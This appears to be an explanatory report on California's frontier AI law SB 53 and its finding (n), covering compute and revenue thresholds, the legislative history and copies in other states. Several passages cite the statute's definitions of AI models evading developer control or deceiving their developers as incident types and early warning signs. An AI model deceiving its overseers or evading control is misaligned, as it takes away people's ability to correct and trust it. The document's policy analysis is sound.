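# Extending Frontier AI Laws to Smaller Models: Legislative Findings and the Case for Later Coverage

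## What do frontier AI laws cover, and which models do they leave out?

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The first in the United States was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, and John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares them with California's. SB 53 is designed to cover only a handful of companies.

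California's lawmakers recognized that some models they left out of SB 53 might become dangerous. The law begins with sixteen legislative findings, which are statements of fact, prediction or purpose that come before the operative rules. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. In finding (n), the Legislature predicted that "foundation models developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" may in the future "pose significant catastrophic risk", and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It explained in finding (k) that it held back in 2025 because it saw a need to track the frontier of research and alert the public to harms from "the very most advanced" systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

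The two findings describe slightly different groups. Finding (k) describes exempting companies that are both small and behind the frontier. Finding (n) uses "or" instead, so it also includes small companies that have reached the frontier and large companies' cheaper models that are behind it. The act doesn't explain this difference, but it affects which companies and models an extension would have to cover.

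### Foundation, frontier, sub-frontier and open-weight models

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition includes the language models behind chatbots but excludes a system that only reads chest X-rays, no matter how much computing power was used to train it.

"Frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable models of its time, but SB 53 defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's lawmakers, describes the covered systems as having significant "computational scale or capabilities", though capability is not part of the statute's definition. A model that crossed the threshold and led the field two years ago is therefore still a frontier model in law after a dozen rivals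 have overtaken it. An efficient developer may also get close to the best models of the day without crossing the threshold, and so never come under the law.

"Sub-frontier" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean less capable than the best models of its time, or below a law's computing threshold. Finding (n) is about models "behind the frontier", which sounds like the first sense, but the act's duties apply only to models above its computing threshold.

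An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run or retrain the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. SB 53 has no separate category for open-weight models. Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, and the developer has the same duties as one that only sells access.

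The act probably leaves out a small firm that downloads a published frontier model and retrains it a little. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required computing power to train the model, and the small firm has used only a small fraction of that. This reading is open to some dispute, because the act also counts "the original training run" towards a modified model's total computing power.

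### The computing number and the revenue test

Training a model means running data through it, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights, over and over. Each pass consists of additions and multiplications, and the total number of them is the training computation. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a standard language model there is a common rule of thumb:

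training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with one trillion weights on seventeen trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold of 10^26. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need more than three thousand years to do this, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about four months.

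SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The law also applies before a model is finished, because a person who has begun training a model meant to exceed the threshold is already a frontier developer.

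The amount of computation used to train a model is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can roughly check it. The Legislature evidently valued this, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, whenever it recommends new definitions, whether they are simple, can be applied early and can be verified by outsiders. But computation is an input used as a proxy for danger, and how good a proxy it is depends on how much ability developers can get from a given amount.

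A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if its gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An Assembly committee had added a revenue test to the bill to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to a California Assembly analysis of July 2025. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory controlled by a high-revenue parent company is also a large frontier developer. A company that has never started a training run above 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer, even if it earns $50 billion a year.

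### Who owes what

The central duty is to publish and follow a safety framework. This document explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in that case, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

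| Duty under SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Other frontier developer | Developer that has never trained above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes, including summaries of risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Yes | No |
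| Send that office summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |

Smaller frontier developers, in the middle column, have lighter duties than the table suggests. Their transparency reports must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer, but need not discuss risks. (Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, assigns the risk summaries to all frontier developers, but the statute requires them only from large ones.) Smaller developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. But the act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so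 a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under the act.

Developers in the last column have no obligations under the act. Frontier developers also don't need a framework or transparency report for their models below 10^26, and the act only encourages them to report incidents involving those models. The whistleblower rules cover foundation models in general, so an employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who reports the same kind of danger at a company that has never trained a frontier model.

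Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a rough estimate that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the design choices that California still has to make.

### Three meanings of "extending the law downward"

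People who want frontier laws to cover more developers may have any of three different changes in mind, and the changes catch different companies.

Lawmakers could bring new models under the law by lowering its computing threshold. A hypothetical company called Northgate, with $2 billion in revenue and a best model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, has no duties under the law today. If the Legislature cut the threshold to 10^25 operations, Northgate would become a large frontier developer. It would have to write a framework and could be fined for violations.

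Lawmakers could instead remove or lower the revenue test. Pell, another invented company, earns $60 million a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It already counts as a frontier developer and files the limited reports. Without the revenue test, it would also have to produce a framework and risk assessments and send the state regular summaries, and it would face penalties. Lowering the test to $100 million would change nothing for Pell. Changing the revenue test would add duties for companies the law already covers, but it wouldn't bring any new models under the law.

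The third possibility requires no vote. Marsh Street, a startup with $20 million in revenue, trained its last model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Computing gets cheaper, and three years later the startup trains a successor with 1.2 × 10^26. Marsh Street has now crossed the law's unchanged compute threshold, perhaps with a model well behind the best of its day, and has the sort of burden that finding (k) was meant to avoid. The Legislature foresaw some of this and required the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier. Such an update could well raise the threshold and release a company like Marsh Street from the law.

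None of the three laws would reliably cover a developer who uses very little computation to give a model a dangerous ability, for instance by retraining someone else's published model. Lowering the computation threshold enough to cover that developer would also bring in many harmless ones.

In November 2026, Newsom's office published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI laws, including baseline standards that would probably apply only to major developers of advanced models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, describes the standards that way. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises "baseline standards for all AI developers", which, taken literally, would remove both tests. The recommendations have no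 legal force until the Legislature acts on them, and legislators can propose new bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### The argument in premises

Finding (n) is a prediction with a suggestion attached. Spelled out as an argument for later coverage, it needs four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities that only frontier models have today will spread to smaller and cheaper models, or to smaller companies.
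2. Those capabilities will still be dangerous when they have spread.
3. Existing laws will miss many of the models or developers that then have them.
4. New legislation can reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, lawmakers should extend frontier laws when that time comes, but the case for extension mostly fails if any one of them does not hold.

The dispute over the first premise is mainly about how fast abilities spread, and whether those that worry lawmakers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, spread as readily as general skill at coding or conversation.

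The second is easier to overlook. An ability that was alarming when one company had it may matter less three years later if defenders have fixed vulnerable software or tightened controls on materials. It may also matter more, because many more people can have access to it. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's dangerous output by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer. This suggests the Legislature did not think that an ability becomes harmless because many models share it.

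The third premise depends on whether computing costs fall faster than training methods improve. Falling costs push more developers over a fixed threshold, as happened to Marsh Street, and to that extent the existing law covers more developers without being amended. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability while staying under the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group formed after Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, discusses this weakness of fixed thresholds. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the working group objected that such thresholds may both miss risky smaller models and overregulate harmless larger ones.

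Finding (n) supports the fourth premise least, because the Legislature said that more legislation may be needed but did not say that it would work. A duty to publish a safety framework costs a company with $60 million in revenue proportionally far more than it costs Google, and it does not address copies of an open-weight model already in circulation. Timing is also difficult, because of what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, and lawmakers who wait may leave the public exposed. The words "at that time" in finding (n) indicate that California chose to wait, but the finding gives no test for when to act.

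## How did California come to make this finding?

California politicians argued about smaller AI models for more than a year before the Legislature enacted finding (n). State Senator Scott Wiener started the debate in 2024 with SB 1047, which was stricter than his later bill, SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models. SB 53 at first required a state official to warn the Legislature if smaller developers became dangerous. Legislators removed that requirement in September 2025 but kept the finding.

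### What SB 1047 would have covered

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. These duties would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The dollar threshold was based on the cost of training a single model, whereas SB 53's is based on the whole company's revenue. A startup with no revenue but enough funding could have met SB 1047's thresholds, but under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties.

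The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on less data and for a particular purpose. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on the bill's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the bill treated the result as a derivative of the original model and extended the original developer's duties to it. A small firm that cheaply retrained someone else's model would therefore have had no duties of its own.

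According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of SB 53 (2025), under SB 1047 a new Board of Frontier Models would also have worked with the state's Government Operations Agency to update which models the bill covered. From 2027 the agency would have set the computing thresholds by regulation, but the dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute. The agency could therefore have adjusted for cheaper training methods only among models that cost more than the statutory amount. Even if it had cut the computing threshold to 10^24 operations, a model that cost $5 million to train would have remained outside the bill.

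### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on large systems even when they did something basic. His remark about smaller models, taken alone, might lead a legislator to extend SB 1047's duties to more developers, while his whole message might lead one to drop the size tests and regulate by use. Newsom did not choose between these remedies, but he did ask for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities",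 meaning evidence about where the technology was heading.

The message gave no example of a dangerous small model, but the committee later described a case that fits. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Someone would still have to make and deliver the substances to use them as weapons, but the case shows that a specialised system can produce alarming results even if its general ability is far below the frontier.

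Finding (n) concerns foundation models, and a system that only designs molecules is too narrow to be one, so the finding does not address Newsom's worry about small specialised models. The Legislature's prediction is therefore narrower than the governor's, covering only general models that come from smaller companies or lag behind the best.

### The working group's advice on thresholds

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the working group that Newsom formed after the veto. They published the California Report on June 17, 2025. Its chapter on scope groups thresholds by what they measure: the developer (its revenue or staff), what went into the model (computing power, data or money), what the model can do in tests, or the model's effect on the world, such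 as how many people use it.

The working group most strongly criticised tests of the developer's size, which it called "generally undesirable". It said small organisations can build influential and possibly risky models, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The Assembly committee listed DeepSeek's R1 among modern frontier models, alongside OpenAI's o3, although DeepSeek reported that training it took only a few percent of the computing power in California's threshold. A size test can also wrongly cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

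The experts viewed training computation more favorably. They thought it was perhaps the most attractive of the cost measures, since data and spending are hard to compare between developers. But they advised lawmakers to use it, if at all, as an "initial filter", an easy way to find the developers who deserve a closer look. SB 53 instead imposes legal duties once a model's training exceeds 10^26 operations, without anyone first examining whether the model is dangerous.

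The group advised that lawmakers should be able to change both the number and the measure itself. For example, they could lower the number from 10^26 to 10^25, or replace the count of operations with a test of how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen. The group pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which starts from a figure of 10^25 operations but lets the regulator consider other evidence, including a model's capabilities and its number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that the figures don't cover.

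### The bill of July 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, 2025. Wiener amended it in the Assembly on July 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), adding duties for "large developers" of foundation models. He defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition had no financial threshold, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted at the time.

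The July bill covered more models than the enacted law does. Once a company counted as a large developer, its safety protocol had to cover its foundation models generally, and it could exclude a model only by explaining why that model posed no material catastrophic risk. A company that trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 2 × 10^25 would have had to cover both unless it justified excluding the second.

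The bill also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. A new definition had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier, but it did not have to be based on computing power. The committee thought it could use capabilities or financial resources instead, which is close to what the working group had recommended. The committee wrote in its commentary that the Attorney General was required to make these updates, but the bill's wording was only that the Attorney General "may adopt regulations". If the Attorney General did not act, the old definition would have stayed in force.

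The committee wrote that it wanted this flexibility because, as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computation to create a model capable of catastrophic harm. This is the closest the committee's analysis comes to explaining finding (n), and it does not estimate how quickly this might happen.

Smaller developers got a procedure of their own. It had three parts:

1. The Attorney General might determine that "less well-resourced developers", or developers "significantly behind the frontier", could create substantial catastrophic risk.
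2. The Attorney General then had to send the Legislature a report promptly, with a proposal for managing that risk.
3. The Attorney General could not add those developers to the definition of "large developer" unless the Legislature passed a new law allowing it.

This arrangement was a compromise. The Attorney General had a duty to raise concerns with legislators but could not regulate small companies alone. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, stressed the protection for small companies in its letter of support. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups disliked the arrangement because the Attorney General could respond to new evidence about large developers with a regulation, but could respond to new evidence about small ones only by asking for a law.

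A more practical weakness was that the duty to report began only after the Attorney General had determined that there was a problem, and the bill did not require anyone to look for one. An Attorney General who never studied smaller developers could therefore have reported nothing without breaking any rule. The bill also did not specify how much risk was "substantial".

### The revenue test arrives

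At its July 16 hearing, the Assembly committee secured Wiener's agreement to add a $100 million revenue test to the computing test. The committee took the figure from a transparency framework Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

The committee introduced this change by quoting the working group's doubts about relying on computing power alone. It then added a test of the developer's size, the kind of test the working group liked least. Combining the two tests removes one of the group's objections, since high revenue alone does not bring a company under the law. But it strengthens the other objection, because a small company that had trained an enormous model would have been covered under the July 8 version and had no duties under the committee's.

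### When the finding first appeared

Finding (n), on smaller companies and models behind the frontier, was already in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed it in July 2025 with the committee's proposed changes marked. The only change marked on the finding was its letter, from (n) to (m). Legislators therefore did not write it in September to make up for removing the Attorney General's duty.

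The letter changed because the committee deleted the preceding finding, which stated that a threshold of 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier of foundation model development" and covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The prediction about smaller companies moved up one place, and later changes to the list made it (n) again. The prediction must therefore have been in the July 8 text, which the committee was amending. It probably entered the bill on that date, because that was when Wiener added the rules for large developers that it qualifies.

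| SB 53 | July 8, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million for the full duties, none for the basic ones |
| A covered developer's models below 10^26 operations | In the safety protocol unless the developer justifies leaving them out | Same | Outside the framework and transparency rules |
| Who can change the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
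| Duty to propose action on smaller developers | Attorney General | Attorney General | None |
| Letter of the finding | (n) | (m) | (n) |

The finding and the duty were in the same bill for about two months. The finding left further legislation for later, and the duty specified who would tell the Legislature when that time had come. The finding therefore looks like the reason for the duty, although nobody involved seems to have said so.

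Unlike the duty, the finding is about models rather than developers, and this difference mattered later. A leading company's cheaper models fall within the finding but would not have triggered the Attorney General's report. In July this had little effect, because the bill already covered most such models through their developers' safety protocols.

### The September amendments

The Assembly amended SB 53 on September 2 and again on September 5. An Assembly floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025) shows that the $500 million revenue test was in the text by September 2. The Legislature's next floor analysis shows that by September 5 the Assembly had also excluded foundation models below the computing threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. Instead, the Department of Technology would make yearly recommendations to the Legislature.

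Excluding models below the threshold widened the gap described in finding (n) more than any other change. The bill had previously covered a large developer's models below the threshold unless the developer gave a reason to exclude them. After the change, the bill's main duties no longer applied to those models, even if the developer considered them dangerous. The Legislature kept its warning about models "behind the frontier" but removed a rule that had covered some of them.

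The duty to report on smaller developers disappeared along with the Attorney General's rulemaking power. The Department of Technology did not take over that duty, since the enacted text in AGORA directs its review towards keeping the definitions focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper published that November, complained that the law "lacks updateability" even though its text states that it may become outdated. The group wanted any federal law to give agencies the authority to begin setting formal standards and to hold companies to them.

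The September amendments narrowed the bill overall, but they left fewer developers of very large models with no duties. Under the July 17 version, a developer with $60 million in revenue that had trained a model above the threshold was exempt. The September text brought that company under the bill by creating the lighter set of duties for every frontier developer. A developer with $300 million in revenue moved from the full set of duties to the lighter one.

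### Who asked for a narrower law?

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", but does not say which opponent asked for which change. The opponents' letters help explain some of the changes more than others.

In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the Legislature should decide who the law covered and that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered" authority over those decisions. They suggested a yearly review by a legislative committee as one alternative. In September, the Assembly removed the Attorney General's power and adopted a similar arrangement, in which an agency would give advice and the Legislature would decide. The groups had also complained in the letter that the bill never defined a "frontier" model and that developers had to justify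 leaving models out of their safety protocols. The September text added a definition and dropped the justification requirement.

The higher revenue test is harder to trace to these letters. The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, complained that the paperwork would burden startups, but the $100 million test already exempted most of them. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed using company size at all. In July it said that smaller models could present much greater risks than larger ones, and in September it repeated that small organisations could build powerful and risky models, citing DeepSeek. It also said in September that the bill covered models above the threshold only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, overlooking the lighter duties for developers with less.

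So a group that opposed SB 53 made much the same point as finding (n), and more forcefully. The group would not necessarily support a law extending the same duties to small companies, because it wanted a test based on risk, which would have exempted some large models and covered some small ones. Anthropic, which supported the bill, took nearly the opposite view in its September letter. It praised the exemptions because it thought smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

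The committee had little time to examine the changes. The Assembly sent the bill back to it because of the amendments. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened the September 11 hearing by allowing two witnesses on each side, with two minutes apiece, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee approved the bill 12–1 that day, and the Assembly passed it 59–7 the next. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan.

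Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. He had objected that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost, but SB 53 still relies on computing power and revenue. Finding (n) is the clearest acknowledgement in SB 53 of his warning about smaller models.

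## What legal force does the finding have, and who has acted on it?

Finding (n) imposes no duty on developers or officials. It can help a court interpret the rest of SB 53, and it might help California defend the law against a constitutional challenge. An Illinois bill repeated the finding word for word in 2026, but the frontier laws that Illinois and New York enacted leave it out. Both laws use the same computing threshold as California's.

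### What courts can do with it

California sorts most of its permanent laws into codes by subject. The Legislature put SB 53's transparency rules in the Business and Professions Code and its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, but left the sixteen findings in an opening section outside the codes. Such a section is still law, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Carter v. Dept. of Veterans Affairs* (2006). Courts may use its statements of intent to interpret the rest of a statute, but those statements "do not confer power, determine rights, or enlarge the scope of a measure".

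Helga Carter, a nurse at a state veterans' home, sued because her employer failed to stop a resident from sexually harassing her. The statute did not make clear whether employers were responsible for harassment by nonemployees, but in 1984 the Legislature had declared in an uncodified section that workplaces should be free of harassment by "clientele". The court treated that word as evidence that the statute covered clients. The declaration helped Carter because it was specific and the operative text was ambiguous.

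Suppose the Attorney General sued Northgate, the invented company whose best model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, for having no safety framework. Quoting finding (n) would not help, because SB 53's computing threshold is unambiguous. The Supreme Court of California decided a similar case, *Jennings v. Marralle*, in which a worker at a business with fewer than five employees claimed age discrimination. The anti-discrimination act exempted employers that small, so the worker relied instead on the state's declared policy against discrimination. The worker lost because the court held that the policy did not cover small employers either.

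Finding (n) could matter more to a small firm that retrains a published frontier model. The act leaves some doubt about whether the original training run counts towards that firm's total. The Legislature wrote in finding (n) that it might need "additional legislation" to deal with smaller companies, which suggests it did not think the act already covered them. The firm's opponent could point to section 5, which requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But one of those purposes, according to finding (k), is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so the firm would probably have the better argument.

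The finding almost certainly can't be used to argue that the July 2025 duty to report on smaller developers, which lawmakers deleted, still applies. California Globe's *Does Legislative Intent Language Trump Statutory Language?* discusses bills that kept their findings after lawmakers removed the proposed changes to the codes. The commentator thinks that a court should look at whether the statute itself changed and not rely on the leftover statement of intent.

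Codifying the finding might not strengthen it much. In *Should Legislative Intent Statements Be Codified?*, a California Globe commentator knows of no California appellate decision that treats codified and uncodified statements differently, although some observers give codified ones more weight because they are easy to find. Because finding (n) is uncodified, a compliance lawyer who looks up SB 53's rules in the Business and Professions Code may never see it.

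The finding doesn't commit later legislators to anything. One legislature generally cannot bind the next through an ordinary statute, and the finding contains no deadline or promise. Lawmakers in 2030 could ignore it, repeal it or extend the law without mentioning it.

If legislators extended the law, they could not easily apply the change to past conduct by calling it a clarification. The court accepted that label in *Carter*, where the old statute was ambiguous and legislators had introduced their amendment within two months of a ruling they disliked. But it also repeated an older rule that courts cannot accept the label when the change is "unmistakable". Cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would be an unmistakable change, and the phrase "additional legislation" in finding (n) would be further evidence of that.

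### Could it help defend SB 53?

A large developer might argue that SB 53 is irrational because it regulates that developer but not smaller rivals whose models the Legislature itself expects may become dangerous. Several United States Supreme Court decisions suggest how a judge would respond, but none of them is about AI, so the following is an inference from their reasoning.

In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. It explained that "reform may take one step at a time" and that legislators may begin with the part of a problem they consider most acute. SB 53 fits this reasoning well, because the Legislature explained in finding (k) why it was starting with the most advanced systems and acknowledged in finding (n) that another step might follow.

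But California would probably win this argument without finding (n). When a law regulates business and neither restricts a fundamental right nor singles out a group such as a race or religion, the Court asks only whether it has a conceivable rational basis. The Court confirmed in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a legislature doesn't have to state its reasons.

The finding might be more useful in a free speech case. SB 53 makes companies publish frameworks and reports, and a developer could object that the state is compelling it to speak. Courts sometimes examine such laws more closely, and a large gap in coverage can then make them doubt the state's motives. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money but let their committees ask for it. The majority reasoned that a state may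 focus on its most pressing concerns and need not address a whole problem at once. California could cite finding (n) as evidence that it saw the gap in SB 53 and meant to revisit it, which would make favouritism towards small companies a less likely explanation.

That would not guarantee a win. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made certain clinics post a notice about state-funded services, partly because the law applied to too few clinics for its stated purpose. The finding could also become less helpful with time. If models below the threshold were giving expert help with pathogens in 2029 and California had done nothing about them, a challenger could quote finding (n) to show that legislators had foreseen the danger.

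*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* is more relevant to a future extension of SB 53 than to the current law. Congress had predicted that many local television stations would be in serious trouble unless cable companies had to carry them. In 1994 the Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence, even though Congress had made detailed findings. It upheld the rule 5–4 in 1997, deferring to Congress's prediction because substantial evidence supported it. Finding (n) is also a prediction, but it contains no estimate of when smaller models will become dangerous or what would make them so. If California extended its disclosure duties and a court applied the *Turner* approach, the state would need evidence about smaller models beyond the finding itself.

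### The act's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53's transparency chapter limits "catastrophic risk" to risks from a frontier developer's frontier models. A model trained with 10^25 operations is too small to qualify, so it cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense, even if it gives someone expert help in making a nerve agent that kills hundreds of people. Finding (n) uses the same phrase for these smaller models. The two uses are consistent because the definition applies only within its own chapter, and the findings are outside it. Still, the act's main rules don't cover the danger that the Legislature was predicting.

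The whistleblower chapter has its own, wider definition, which covers risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models.

| Whose model is it? | Can it pose a "catastrophic risk" under the transparency chapter? | Under the whistleblower chapter? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer's, trained above 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| A frontier developer's, trained at or below 10^26 | No | Yes |
| That of a developer that has never begun training above 10^26 | No | No |

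The narrower definition causes an odd problem with incident reports. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving foundation models that are not frontier models. Yet each of the four kinds of critical safety incident involves a frontier model:

- someone gets at its weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
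- a loss of control over it causes death or injury;
- it deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk.

The clause literally encourages reports of something that cannot happen, so a court would probably read it as covering incidents that would have qualified if the model had been large enough. Even on that reading, the clause applies only to frontier developers, so it doesn't encourage a company like Northgate to report anything.

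These gaps affect what lawmakers will learn. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Legislators would hear about a disaster involving a smaller model anyway, but they might not hear that one had deceived its developer and tried to get around its controls. Such behavior could be an early sign that the prediction in finding (n) was coming true.

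Whistleblowers are a more promising source. The Attorney General must also publish a yearly summary of their reports, starting on the same date, and may pass individual reports to the Legislature. If a safety employee at a leading laboratory thinks one of its cheaper models is dangerous and reports it, lawmakers could therefore learn of the problem.

### The Department of Technology's review

The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on the act's definitions are due by January 1, 2027. Besides aiming to keep those definitions on the frontier and on well-resourced developers, the department must take five things into account, according to the text in AGORA:

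1. Similar thresholds in international standards or in federal rules on catastrophic risk. If a federal law or regulation defines the terms, the department must follow that definition as far as the act's purposes allow.
2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a developer can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply to it.
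4. How simple it is to work out who and what the law covers.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

None of these concerns how dangerous the excluded models have become. The last three favour training computation over tests of what a model can do. The first could lead to wider coverage if Congress adopted a lower threshold, but only if the department decided that threshold suited a law about frontier models.

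Suppose that by 2028 the leading models take 10^28 operations to train, while a startup can match the best models of 2025 with 10^25 operations. A department following its instructions might well recommend raising the threshold to 10^27. The law would then no longer cover a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and that model would join the group described in the warning in finding (n). The instructions would not require the department to study the startup.

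The department could still discuss smaller models. It must assess evidence "relevant to the purposes of this chapter", a phrase broad enough to include work on how capabilities spread, and nothing forbids it from adding a warning to its report. Legislators can also amend the act without waiting for a recommendation. But no official is responsible for telling them that the time mentioned in finding (n) has arrived.

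### What Illinois and New York copied

Illinois legislators considered at least three bills modelled on California's SB 53. One of them, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, contains thirteen of SB 53's sixteen findings with small changes. The drafters dropped only the three that praise California's AI industry or refer to California's working group. They kept finding (k) almost intact, copied finding (n) exactly, and put both inside the proposed act, next to its definitions.

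The same bill does little about the danger it predicts. Its catastrophic-risk duties depend on the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California's and almost the same revenue test. Two provisions could cover smaller companies, but neither deals with a cheap model that can help someone build a weapon. The first would treat a company that buys all the rights to a frontier model as that model's developer, which could cover a small company that never trained one. The second sets a much lower revenue test, $25 million, for companies whose chatbots have at least a million monthly users. Those companies would have to publish plans for protecting children, but the bill defines "child safety risk" only in terms of frontier developers' own chatbots, so it is unclear how much a smaller company would have to do.

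Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no findings, and its definitions directly follow its title.

A third bill, SB 3312, follows California's law closely. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced it in February 2026, and it is also called the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It has no findings either, but it copies California's yearly review of definitions, with an Illinois department in charge. One clause still mentions incident reports "to the State of California". Since some drafters copied California this closely, finding (n) in SB 3261 is weak evidence that anyone in Illinois had studied smaller models and reached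 the same conclusion.

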